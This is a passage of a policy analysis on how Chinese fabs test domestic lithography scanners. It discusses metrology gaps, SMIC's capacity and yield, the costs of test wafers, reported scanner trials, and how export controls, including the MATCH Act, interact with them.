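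The suppliers include SiCarrier, AMEC and Skyverse, which Geopolitechs counts among China's top equipment companies. The range of products a company sells is weak evidence of their quality. Metrology tools include instruments that measure the thickness of a film as well as those that measure overlay to a fraction of a nanometre, and a fab may buy many of the simpler film-thickness instruments. SiCarrier is particularly hard to assess because its claims about revenue and customers are unverified, according to American Affairs.

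Weak Chinese metrology would probably do limited damage to the testing of immersion DUV machines. In the earlier example with split lots, replacing a poor overlay instrument with a good one saved about a quarter of the wafers. The developer also needs few instruments and has ways to get foreign ones. SMIC has some, and Japan's export list leaves out many tools that measure lines and overlay on ordinary wafers.

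Rare defects are a bigger problem. Engineers have to inspect many millions of contact holes to find faults that affect one in a million, as imec wanted to do with High-NA. Electron-beam tools detect the smallest defects but work slowly. A developer with one old instrument could measure the scanner's overlay quite well but learn almost nothing about such faults.

EUV masks may be the most serious gap. Mask defects and faults in the scanner's optics both print at the same place in every exposure field, so engineers need to inspect the mask before they can attribute an error to the scanner. American Affairs lists EUV mask inspection among the capabilities China still needs, and finds no Chinese supplier with a proven machine for writing advanced EUV masks. Japan restricts exports of the inspection tools. Imported mask writers already in China could make some test masks, but those masks would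 still need to be inspected.

### SMIC's capacity and yield

AI Futures Project's version of the argument also depends on how many advanced wafers China can process. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners for about 70,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below, split equally between two Shanghai fabs. It estimates that one of them probably reached its full capacity of 35,000 a month in 2025. With new lines at Hua Hong and in Huawei's network, the national total could approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026.

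These figures describe what the equipment could support, and actual output may be lower. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, says China's advanced logic capacity has grown only to a limited extent since 2020, but does not give a figure in wafers.

There is no good estimate for 5 nm alone. SMIC's newest process, N+3, is sometimes called 5 nm-class, but Patel and colleagues put it at about 6 nm. As of early 2026, no teardown of a Chinese product had clearly shown that SMIC was making 5 nm chips on a commercial scale. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told The Economist that he thinks China's chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have (article carried by the Hindustan Times, December 2026).

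The same article says that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography tools at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent. American Affairs reports a much lower yield for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, with fewer than ten working dies out of roughly 60 on a wafer, or at most 15 per cent.

The yield models from the earlier section convert these figures into defect densities. If a 300 mm wafer holds 60 dies, each die is about 8.5 cm².

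| Yield | Defects per cm², Poisson model | Defects per cm², clustered model (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

In the earlier example, the cleaner line had a total of 0.10 defects per cm² and the weaker line had 0.35. SMIC would be close to the cleaner line if its yield were 40 per cent, and somewhere between the two or about level with the weaker line if its yield were 15 per cent. If the scanner again causes 0.05 defects per cm² and engineers halve that, then under the Poisson model they would need about 7 wafers per group to detect the improvement at a 40 per cent yield, and about 29 at 15 per cent.

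These densities are probably too high, because not every failed die has a defect. Some failed dies work but are too slow or use too much power, and Patel and colleagues mention rumours of this problem with SMIC's large chips. But the 40 per cent figure may refer to smaller dies, which would imply more defects per square centimetre.

### What a test programme would cost

Suppose a scanner developer gets all its test wafers from SMIC's advanced lines, each one uses as much capacity as a production wafer, and none produces a chip for sale. SMIC could otherwise have used that capacity to make Ascend dies, getting 24 working dies per wafer at a 40 per cent yield or 9 at 15 per cent.

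| Test wafers a year | Test wafers a month | Share of 70,000 a month | Share of one fab's 35,000 | Dies lost a year at 40% yield | Dies lost a year at 15% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 | 0.12% | 0.24% | 24,000 | 9,000 |
| 5,000 | 417 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 120,000 | 45,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,667 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 480,000 | 180,000 |

Testing would actually use less capacity than that, because a short loop uses only a few of the line's tools, and in a split lot the half that goes through the ASML scanner can still become ordinary chips. If SMIC's real capacity is half the estimate, even 20,000 test wafers a year would use less than 5 per cent of it.

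The lost dies look more serious beside the US government's estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. But even if each chip contained two dies, SMIC would have needed only about 17,000 wafers at a yield of 40 per cent, or 2 per cent of its estimated annual capacity. Either SMIC makes far fewer advanced wafers than American Affairs estimates, most of them become other products, or something else limits the number of AI chips. The committee cites an analysis in which the limit for 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. If so, many of the lost dies would never have become AI chips.

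How much a developer can learn from these wafers depends on the size of the fault it is looking for, because coarse faults take far fewer wafers to detect than fine ones. In the earlier example, detecting a half-nanometre shift on the poor line took about 520 wafers with split lots, 260 in each group. A thousand wafers a year are not quite enough for two such comparisons, while 5,000 are enough for nine and 20,000 for 38.

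SMIC could spare the wafers for a test but may be reluctant to give up the time, because Huawei and several smaller chip designers are competing for its advanced capacity, and a test can occupy tools and experienced engineers for longer than the wafer count implies. In May 2026 Richard Chang, SMIC's founder, and Gerald Yin, the head of AMEC, urged Chinese fabs on state television to try domestic equipment on working production lines. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers, about 0.14 per cent of SMIC's estimated monthly capacity. His public appeal suggests that fabs are reluctant to run even small trials. Yin blamed the fabs' habit of choosing foreign tools, and added that even the largest foreign companies' new machines usually need two to three years of tuning at leading fabs.

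Running more wafers cannot always make up for lost time. If a full flow takes three months and engineers wait for the results before they make the next change, they get four rounds a year, whether each round has 50 wafers or 500. Good metrology gives them some of the answers within days.

For testing immersion DUV machines, China mainly lacks fab time. SMIC has suitable tools and enough wafers, so a Chinese developer mostly needs SMIC to make room on a busy line. For EUV at 5 nm and beyond, China mainly lacks good enough tools, especially for etching through thin resist, finding rare defects and checking masks. Extra capacity on a 7 nm line would not solve those problems, so AI Futures Project's argument is stronger on tool quality than on the number of wafers.

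Wafers could run short later, when an EUV scanner is ready for long production runs. ASML's NXE:3300B machines exposed about 15,000 wafers a month on average. That would be 21 per cent of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity if every wafer went through the full process. But by that stage, a growing number of the wafers would carry chips SMIC could sell.

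## How Chinese lithography machines have fared in Chinese fabs

Chinese fabs have been testing Chinese immersion scanners since at least 2025, but neither the fabs nor the developers have published throughput, overlay error or yield figures for any of them. No report describes a Chinese EUV machine exposing a wafer. People mostly attribute the slow progress to lenses, light sources and imported parts, and rarely to the deposition, etching and metrology tools used alongside the scanner.

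The table gives the highest stage of testing for which there is public evidence.

| Machine | Where it has run | Highest stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE dry scanners, 365 and 248 nm light | Production lines of Chinese logic and memory makers | Production runs | SMEE's own figures |
| SMEE dry scanner, 193 nm light (90 nm class) | – | Unclear | Conflicting press reports |
| SMEE immersion scanner (28 nm class) | An unnamed customer | Unclear | SMEE's statement, second-hand |
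| Yuliangsheng immersion scanner | SMIC and Huawei | Probably full flows for simpler chips | Anonymous sources |
| Aishengna immersion scanner | Meant for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT | Fab validation, starting in 2026 | Anonymous sources |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Its own laboratory | Source and optics tests | Anonymous sources |

### SMEE's machines

SMEE's most successful scanners are dry machines that use light of 365 nm (i-line) or 248 nm (KrF, after the krypton fluoride laser). In November 2026 the company said that these machines had processed more than 10 million wafers on customers' production lines and had an effective operating rate above 92 per cent, Global Times reports. SMEE did not say how many machines were involved. A scanner that exposes 100 wafers an hour for 92 per cent of the year processes about 800,000, so 10 million wafers would take about 12 machine-years, which even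 a small fleet could have supplied. SMEE also said that its machines match foreign ones in imaging but are still catching up in overlay and throughput.

The record of SMEE's 90 nm-class scanner, the SSA600, is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that SMEE built a prototype in 2011 but never achieved sustained commercial sales. But TrendForce's *Decoding China’s Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025) reports that the series had entered mass production. Both could be true if "mass production" means that SMEE builds the machines in series, whether or not many fabs use them. A government contract from December 2025 gives a firmer idea of what SMEE can deliver. The company is to supply a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm for about 110 million yuan ($16 million), Tom's Hardware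 reports.

No fab has confirmed testing SMEE's immersion scanner. In late 2023 one of SMEE's shareholders, Zhangjiang Group, wrote on social media that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, and then withdrew the claim. At a trade fair in 2026, SMEE said that a customer was in the final stage of validating the machine, according to a post on a Chinese finance site cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware wrote that summer that no fab had ever deployed the machine. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because a machine can be in validation for a long time without being deployed.

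Until October 2022, Chinese fabs could import almost everything they needed for a 90 nm line. SMEE had a prototype for more than a decade before then but sold few machines, so a shortage of etching or metrology tools is unlikely to explain its low sales.

### Immersion machines at SMIC and other fabs

In September 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025), published in the Chinese state press, relied on the newspaper's account. The machine resembles ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008, which ASML designed for 32 nm-class chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it had more likely just printed its first patterns than made any chips. SMIC reportedly hoped to use such machines in production from 2027.

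A year later the tests had apparently advanced. SMIC and other chipmakers were trying the machine, and Huawei was running it on its own production lines, according to TrendForce's summary of a second Financial Times report. The machine is meant for AI chips, but the fabs were testing it on simpler ones while engineers kept refining it. Testing on actual chips implies full flows, or at least short loops. Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* instead describes SMIC as using multipatterning in these tests to make 7 nm-class chips, while TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML* describes multipatterning only as a plan. TrendForce's account of tests on simpler chips is more plausible, since a fab would normally start with single exposures, where small overlay errors do less harm.

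In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun to manufacture immersion scanners. A day later, Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Aishengna. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Potkin's source expected the machine to need further testing and said it was far from matching ASML's models. The fabs want the first machines for validation, not volume production, and BIN.ua's *Конкурент ASML* notes that qualifying them may take many months.

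The reports disagree about how many machines exist. Two days after Potkin described the deliveries as still to come, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. In September the Financial Times reported a year-end target of 12 machines for Yuliangsheng rather than Aishengna. The two companies share an address in Shanghai, and Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's engineers, so the two targets may cover some of the same machines. An earlier count of three Yuliangsheng machines at three fabs by late 2025 originated on a YouTube channel.

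None of these reports names the etchers, deposition tools or measuring instruments used on the test wafers. But SMIC's lines contain many foreign tools, so poor equipment around the scanner is unlikely to be the main problem there. CXMT could also be a useful test site. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that CXMT will process around 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so a test that used 1,000 wafers a month would use about 0.3 per cent of that capacity. CXMT also has a strong reason to take part, because it has no EUV machines and makes its densest memory by multipatterning, which keeps its immersion scanners busy.

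### EUV and electron-beam machines

*China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) summarises what people familiar with the project told Reuters about the Shenzhen EUV prototype, which has been making light since early 2025. Former ASML engineers helped build it, using some components from older ASML equipment and from used lithography machines sold at auction. It fills almost an entire factory floor, and its builders made it bigger than ASML's machines to get more light. An optics institute in Changchun integrated EUV light into an optical system in early 2025, but its optics are still less accurate than those of Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors.

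Weak light alone would probably not stop the prototype from printing a first pattern. ASML's alpha demo tools printed their first patterns with no more than about 10 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. If the Shenzhen machine had even a tenth of the Harbin group's power, the mirrors or difficulty getting all the parts to work together would be a likelier reason for the delay than weak light.

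Harbin's light source may not be in the Shenzhen machine, and published power figures are hard to compare. The start-up Langdao Silex claims more than 15 watts for its own source, which it exhibited in autumn 2026 without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the company measures the light at the plasma that emits it. ASML measures the light after a mirror has collected it, by which point much of it has been lost.

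Exposing a first wafer requires a track, resist and an electron microscope, but not an etcher. The export controls on etching and deposition tools therefore cannot explain why the prototype has not exposed a wafer. AI Futures Project's claim about EUV concerns a stage of testing that the Shenzhen engineers have not reached, so their slow progress so far is not evidence for or against it.

Another Chinese machine, Xizhi, needs no EUV light because it writes patterns directly onto the wafer with an electron beam. The Hangzhou city government announced it in 2025, and officials claimed that it could write lines as narrow as 8 nm and was entering application tests. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that such machines are far too slow to make chips in volume, because they draw the pattern point by point. They are useful for research and for making masks. If Xizhi performs as described,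 it might help a scanner developer make test masks, although someone would still have to inspect them.

CSIS also advises caution about all such announcements, because local governments, universities and companies in China compete for money and attention from Beijing and so have an incentive to exaggerate. The reports about Aishengna and the Shenzhen project rely instead on a few anonymous sources, who may each know only part of a secret programme.

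### Explanations for the slow progress

Optics are the best-documented obstacle for immersion machines. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*), and other reports suggest that the lenses came from the second-hand market. A developer can build a few prototypes with second-hand lenses, but it can hardly plan on them for dozens of machines a year. Frank Rohmund of Zeiss puts Chinese lithography optics 15 years behind Zeiss's, according to Xataka's *Zeiss asegura que China va 15 años por detrás de sus ópticas*. Rohmund has an interest in saying so, but Yuliangsheng's choice of lenses suggests that its engineers also see a large gap.

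Light sources are another weak point. SMEE is said to use a laser from the Chinese company RSLaser in its 28 nm machine, but Tom's Hardware describes RSLaser's 193 nm prototype as suitable only for 90 and 65 nm-class tools. Huawei's investment arm has backed RSLaser and a Fujian company developing projection lenses.

Some other critical parts of the Aishengna machine come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited output in 2026. The delays explain why there are only about five machines, but they aren't evidence of how well the machines work.

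Inexperience in the fabs may also contribute. SemiAnalysis has put the defect density of SMIC's 7 nm process near 0.14 per square centimetre, about twice that of TSMC's 5 and 6 nm processes. That fits the yield of about 40 per cent industry insiders have reported for advanced Chinese chips. But SMIC made those chips with ASML scanners, and outsiders can't tell how many of the defects come from inexperience, from poorer tools or from the extra steps of multipatterning. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that identical tools can produce different results depending on their condition and their operators.

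Chinese fabs also prefer ASML's machines and can still buy some of them. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML scanners for about three years, according to TecnoAndroid. ASML's sales to China more than doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. A fab with spare ASML scanners has little commercial reason to give up production time to test a Chinese prototype.

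The sources discuss complementary tools only in general terms. In HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主*, an article about SMEE's new dry machines, the commentator Song Zhongping argues that China's real difficulty is getting a whole line of tools to work together with a good yield and at a reasonable cost. Tom's Hardware points to the track. Tokyo Electron has about 90 per cent of the world market and says it supplies all the tracks used in EUV production, while the leading Chinese maker, Kingsemi, has reached the 28 nm class. Chinese companies also supply less than 1 per cent of the resist for immersion machines. For EUV, Ahn also lists masks and the control of stray particles and hydrogen inside the machine. None of these sources describes a scanner test that failed or took longer because of another tool.

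That silence is weak evidence against the claim, at least for immersion machines. Sources have told reporters where Yuliangsheng gets its lenses, which suppliers are late and that engineers in Shenzhen work under false names. If a lack of etchers were the main obstacle, someone would probably have mentioned it. But lenses are more newsworthy than overlay instruments, and most of the sources seem to know more about the scanners than about the fabs. Poor tools can also slow a test without anyone noticing, because engineers who cannot trace a fault to the etcher may blame the scanner.

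### How to tell the explanations apart

Tom's Hardware suggests three signs of real progress: production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published throughput and yield, delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027, and a first wafer from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. These would show whether the programme is succeeding, but if it fails, they would reveal little about the cause.

Results from split lots at SMIC, in which an ASML scanner exposes half the wafers and a Chinese scanner exposes the rest, would be more informative. If only the Chinese scanner's half is bad, that scanner is the cause. If both halves are bad, the problem lies in the rest of the line. Engineers could also compare the pattern in the resist with the pattern after etching. A pattern that is good in the resist but deteriorates in the etcher would support AI Futures Project's argument, while a poor pattern in the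 resist would point to the scanner, the track or the resist itself.

The Yuliangsheng machine has run both at SMIC and on Huawei's lines, so its performance at the two companies can also be compared. SMIC has more experience and probably better tools. If the same model performs much worse at Huawei, the fab's other tools and its engineers strongly affect the results. One way to separate these two effects would be to move a good overlay instrument to the weaker line, since better measurements should help within weeks, while experienced engineers take years to train.

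Operating records would help distinguish between the other explanations. A scanner with a poor light source or unreliable parts stops often or runs slowly, even if the wafers are never etched. If a scanner is usually available but the fab sends it few wafers, the fab's reluctance is the more likely obstacle.

SMIC, Huawei and their suppliers presumably have most of this information and have no reason to publish it, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. For example, a scanner developer that starts buying etchers and electron microscopes for its own site, or ships its wafers to distant fabs for processing, is probably short of suitable tools nearby.

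### Whether controls make fabs more willing to test

Export controls may also help Chinese scanner developers by giving fabs a reason to test machines they once refused. TecnoAndroid argues that SMIC would never normally have risked lower yields and financial losses by installing experimental scanners while it could buy from ASML. The experience of two Chinese developers fits this account. SMEE's 2011 prototype found no lasting market while imports were easy. Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, had a machine at SMIC within about three years.

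A developer could gain more from a fab willing to test its machines than it loses from the fab's poor tools. In the earlier example with invented figures, a production line with poor tools needed nearly four times as many wafers as a good one to detect the same half-nanometre shift. A developer that gets ten times as many test wafers as before would still learn more on the poor production line, and one that previously had no access to a fab would gain even more. But extra wafers do not help if the etcher destroys the finest printed features on all of them.

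ASML's executives make a broader version of the argument. In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, criticised the MATCH Act, an American bill to further restrict sales and servicing of immersion scanners. He said the bill would lead China to develop its own machines faster, but also that limits on immersion technology "might slow down China". The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

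Analysts who don't share ASML's stake in the controls have made similar points. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, that the controls slowed China's most advanced work in the short term. But he thinks Beijing can keep funding the industry without worrying about returns, which makes Chinese companies partly immune to sanctions. The economist Geoffrey Williams expects China to respond to restrictions by developing alternative technologies.

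China has been trying to replace foreign scanners since at least 2015. In the CSIS paper on allied controls, Gregory Allen cites a Chinese roadmap from September of that year that called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and to produce immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time, although no significant American controls applied to the company yet.

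Allen accepts that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies want domestic tools more, but wanting tools is not enough to build them, especially without American parts and expertise. He also points out that China came to dominate the production of solar cells and the equipment for making them without any American controls to spur it on. Fear of future controls can even temporarily reduce demand for Chinese tools, because fabs stockpile foreign ones.

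Allen's history is good evidence against the claim that export controls created the Chinese lithography programme, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they changed fabs' behaviour. The 2015 roadmap set targets for scanners, but it did not get fabs to adopt SMEE's machines in large numbers. Fabs' behaviour changed between then and 2025, and the restrictions on ASML are an obvious possible cause.

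Chinese fabs also face domestic pressure to buy Chinese tools. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese makers, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has also been pressing fabs to take Chinese tools. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described Huawei's role to the Financial Times as "project management", and Stanciuc argues that China previously lacked anyone with enough money and influence to make a fab commit to an unproven machine. But the purchasing rule and Huawei's campaign are probably responses to the export controls, at least in part.

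The controls have probably made Chinese fabs more willing to test immersion scanners, but there is much less evidence that they have improved the scanners. Yuliangsheng still depended on German lenses after a year of tests at SMIC, and a fab that finds a lens is poor cannot make a better one. The programme is also behind the roadmap China drew up before the controls, which called for immersion machines before 2025. Aishengna began production in 2026. The original date may have been unrealistic, and the delay might have been longer without the controls.

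The argument that controls make fabs more willing to test Chinese machines also applies mainly to controls on scanners. SMIC tests Chinese scanners because it might lose access to ASML's machines and the maintenance they need. Restrictions on etchers and overlay instruments don't give it that reason, but they do encourage it to try Chinese etchers, which could eventually make its lines better places to test a scanner. A further incentive would make little difference for EUV, because no Chinese fab has ever been able to use an ASML EUV machine, so the fabs already have every reason to test a Chinese one as soon as it can expose wafers.

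## How these controls combine with controls on lithography machines

Chinese fabs face controls on both scanners and complementary tools, and each set of controls changes the effect of the other. A fab short only of scanners has spare time on its etching and deposition tools, which it can use to test a Chinese scanner. If the fab is short of both, testing means giving up chips it could have sold. The balance between the two shortages may soon shift, because the US Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, which would cut China off from most of the immersion scanners it can still buy.

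### The scanners China can still buy

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed to restrict some immersion machines too, but SemiAnalysis pointed out that nobody had said which older models would be covered. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and later models in September 2023, and for the older NXT:1980i a year later. In practice China can no longer buy the newer models, but the Dutch government can still approve individual sales of the NXT:1980i, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*.

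The NXT:1980i is good enough for 7 nm chips. Its resolution is 38 nm, and the overlay error between successive layers printed on two matched machines is about 2.5 nm, which is small enough for multipatterning. Ball (2025), of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, told a US House committee that the Netherlands lets certain Chinese firms buy the model for making older chips. The machines then go into storage or into more advanced production lines. According to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, companies that cannot buy the NXT:1980i can also use machines they bought before the rules changed, or illegally get machines from companies that can still buy them.

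### How many immersion scanners China has

The most detailed count comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, another Washington think tank. It estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, not counting those in foreign companies' Chinese fabs. The total includes 270 NXT:1980i scanners and 28 of later models. Chinese chipmakers bought more than half of the 343 in two years, about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for over $13 billion.

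Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can reconstruct these figures from ASML's accounts, and that some of the machines may not be running. But ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so the estimate would give China about 70 per cent of them. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had sales data from ASML, also found that most of the immersion scanners sold in 2024 went to China. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in China, more than double the number at the end of 2023. This is probably the same count, covering only immersion scanners, since China also has many dry DUV machines.

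China's advanced logic lines need only a small part of its stock of 343 immersion scanners. According to the American Enterprise Institute, an NXT:1980-series scanner that never stopped could expose about 2.4 million wafers a year, or 200,000 a month. American Affairs expects China's capacity to approach roughly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If each scanner manages half its maximum and each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, that output would take 40 scanners. The 40 exposures are an assumption. The institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, but dry machines can print many of the coarser layers. Even if immersion scanners did every step, China would need only about 80 of them.

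Most of China's other immersion scanners are presumably used to make memory or older logic chips. If China could not import any more scanners, it could still move some of these to its advanced lines and make fewer of those chips. So China as a whole is not short of immersion scanners for 7 nm chips, though an individual company such as SMIC may be, because many of the machines belong to other chipmakers.

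### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. Scanners and etching tools are complements when the fab follows a fixed recipe. If each wafer needs 40 exposures and 160 passes through other tools, a fab with too few scanners gains nothing from buying another etcher.

Lithography machines and deposition and etching tools become substitutes when the fab can change the recipe, as it does in multipatterning. One kind of multipatterning relies on spacers, the thin films on both sides of each printed line. According to a published comparison cited by Tom's Hardware, SMIC's 7 nm process needs roughly 19 masks for layers made with spacers, up to the second layer of metal wiring, while TSMC's N7+ process, which uses EUV, needs about 10.

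Etchers cannot fully replace a better scanner, because multipatterning also needs more exposures. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Withholding EUV therefore increases a fab's need for immersion scanners and for deposition and etching tools.

A fab without EUV can split a dense layer over two exposures, which takes more scanner time, or print it once and double the lines with spacers, which takes more deposition and etching. Spacers work best for regular patterns such as parallel lines, so the fab can use them for only some of its layers.

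### A model of a chip line

A simple model shows how the two kinds of control interact. The line's output depends on whichever tools run out of time first:

wafers a month = the smaller of S ÷ s and E ÷ e

Here S is the number of exposures that the immersion scanners can make in a month, and s is the number each wafer needs. E and e are the same quantities for passes through an etching or deposition tool. The fab can use three recipes:

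| Recipe | Immersion exposures per wafer | Etching and deposition passes per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| With EUV | 31 | 124 |
| Without EUV | 40 | 160 |
| Without EUV, more spacers | 35 | 185 |

The nine-exposure difference between the first two recipes comes from the comparison of 19 masks with 10. The other figures are invented. EUV removes four passes through other tools for each exposure it saves, while extra spacers add five for each exposure they save.

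With no controls, the line has 12 immersion scanners, 120 etching and deposition tools, and as many EUV machines as it needs. Each immersion scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month, and each etching or deposition tool handles 40,000 passes a month. Lithography controls remove all the EUV machines and four of the immersion scanners. Controls on complementary tools remove 40 of the etching and deposition tools. In each case, the fab chooses the recipe that produces the most wafers.

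| Controls | Immersion scanners | Other tools | Wafers a month | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, plus EUV | 120 | 38,700 | none |
| Lithography only | 8 | 120 | 22,900 | 12% of other tools |
| Complementary tools only | 12, plus EUV | 80 | 25,800 | 33% of immersion scanners |
| Both | 8 | 80 | 20,000 | none |

The fab loses about 16,000 wafers a month under lithography controls alone and about 13,000 under controls on complementary tools alone. Under both, it loses about 19,000, much less than the sum, because a fab that is already short of scanners has less use for the other tools.

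Once the lithography controls are in place, the controls on complementary tools reduce output by only another 2,900 wafers, all because the fab has to change its recipe. With 120 complementary tools, it can save scanner time by using more spacers, but with 80 it has to go back to the ordinary recipe without EUV. Controls on complementary tools therefore add to lithography controls mainly by making multipatterning harder.

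The result depends on how tight each control is. If the fab had only 60 other tools with both controls in place, it would make 15,000 wafers a month and a quarter of its scanner capacity would be idle. A ban on further scanner sales would then not affect its output until the fab obtained more etchers.

### What a test costs in each case

Suppose a developer tests a Chinese scanner on this line with 1,000 short-loop wafers a month. Each wafer gets one exposure on the Chinese scanner and eight passes through the other tools. Under lithography controls alone, the test doesn't reduce production, because the other tools have over 570,000 spare passes each month. Under both sets of controls, the fab has to make about 50 fewer wafers for sale.

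Full-flow tests displace more production wafers. If the Chinese scanner prints ten of the layers on each of 1,000 test wafers, the ASML scanners still have to print the rest. Under lithography controls alone, the fab loses about 710 production wafers, because each test wafer needs less ASML scanner time than an ordinary one. Under both sets of controls, each test wafer displaces one production wafer, so the fab loses 1,000. Some test wafers may yield chips good enough to sell, which would reduce the loss in both cases.

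Adding controls on etching and deposition tools to those on lithography machines slightly raises the cost of a test for a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, but it has a larger effect on what the fab gains if the test succeeds. A Chinese scanner that works at half the speed of ASML's adds 50,000 exposures a month. Under lithography controls alone, that lets the fab make about 1,400 more wafers a month. Under both sets of controls, the fab can't make any more wafers, because its etching and deposition tools are already fully occupied. A fab that is short of etching and deposition tools as well as scanners therefore has much less reason to help a scanner developer, unless it expects to lose its ASML machines or can buy more etchers from Chinese makers.

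Chinese fabs can increasingly do the latter. As Chinese etchers become more common, fabs will move from the case with both controls towards the case with lithography controls alone, where they give up the least and gain the most by testing a domestic scanner.

The model leaves out metrology, yield and the time wafers spend waiting between tools. It also treats all etchers as equally good. This simplification is reasonable for immersion scanners but not for EUV at 5 nm, because a fab cannot complete the test without an etcher that can etch through thin resist, no matter how many other etchers are idle.

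### ASML scanners in the tests of Chinese ones

Lithography controls can also hinder testing directly, because developers need established scanners to test new ones. Even fabs with EUV machines use them only for the most critical layers and print the rest with immersion and dry DUV scanners, as Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* explains. When engineers test the Shenzhen EUV prototype in full process flows, they will need good immersion scanners to print most of the chip.

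Developers of immersion scanners need ASML machines as a reference, for example to expose the other half of a split lot. The NXT:1980i's overlay error of 2.5 nm between matched machines is a useful benchmark. If a Chinese scanner prints on top of an ASML layer with an error of 6 nm, engineers know roughly how much they have to reduce it.

A developer needs only one or two ASML scanners as references, so a ban on new sales would hardly affect testing. Poor maintenance of those scanners could do more harm. If the reference scanner drifts, the Chinese machine will look better than it is. If the ASML machine prints the layer underneath, its drift will also appear in the Chinese machine's overlay measurements. The developer would have to keep checking the reference machine, which requires good metrology.

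### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would tighten both kinds of control. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate in April 2026. Its main aim is to make Dutch and Japanese rules as strict as the American ones.

The Act would work in two ways. One is to ban sales of certain equipment to anyone in China. As introduced, the ban covered immersion scanners and cryogenic (very cold) etching tools, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. An amendment soon removed the etching tools. That left immersion scanners as the only equipment under the new countrywide ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

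The other part of the Act does reach deposition, etching and metrology tools, but only at particular fabs. It names five companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) and covers all the fabs that they and their affiliates run. The restrictions apply to everything under US export rules, including spare parts and technical support. The Act would also write the existing American controls on complementary tools into law, so that no president could relax them alone, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

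These provisions would cover most of the places where Chinese scanners are being tested. They might not cover the developers' own laboratories, because SMEE, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna are not among the five names. Section 744.23 already restricts American sales to those laboratories, but the gap for unlisted Japanese measuring tools would probably remain.

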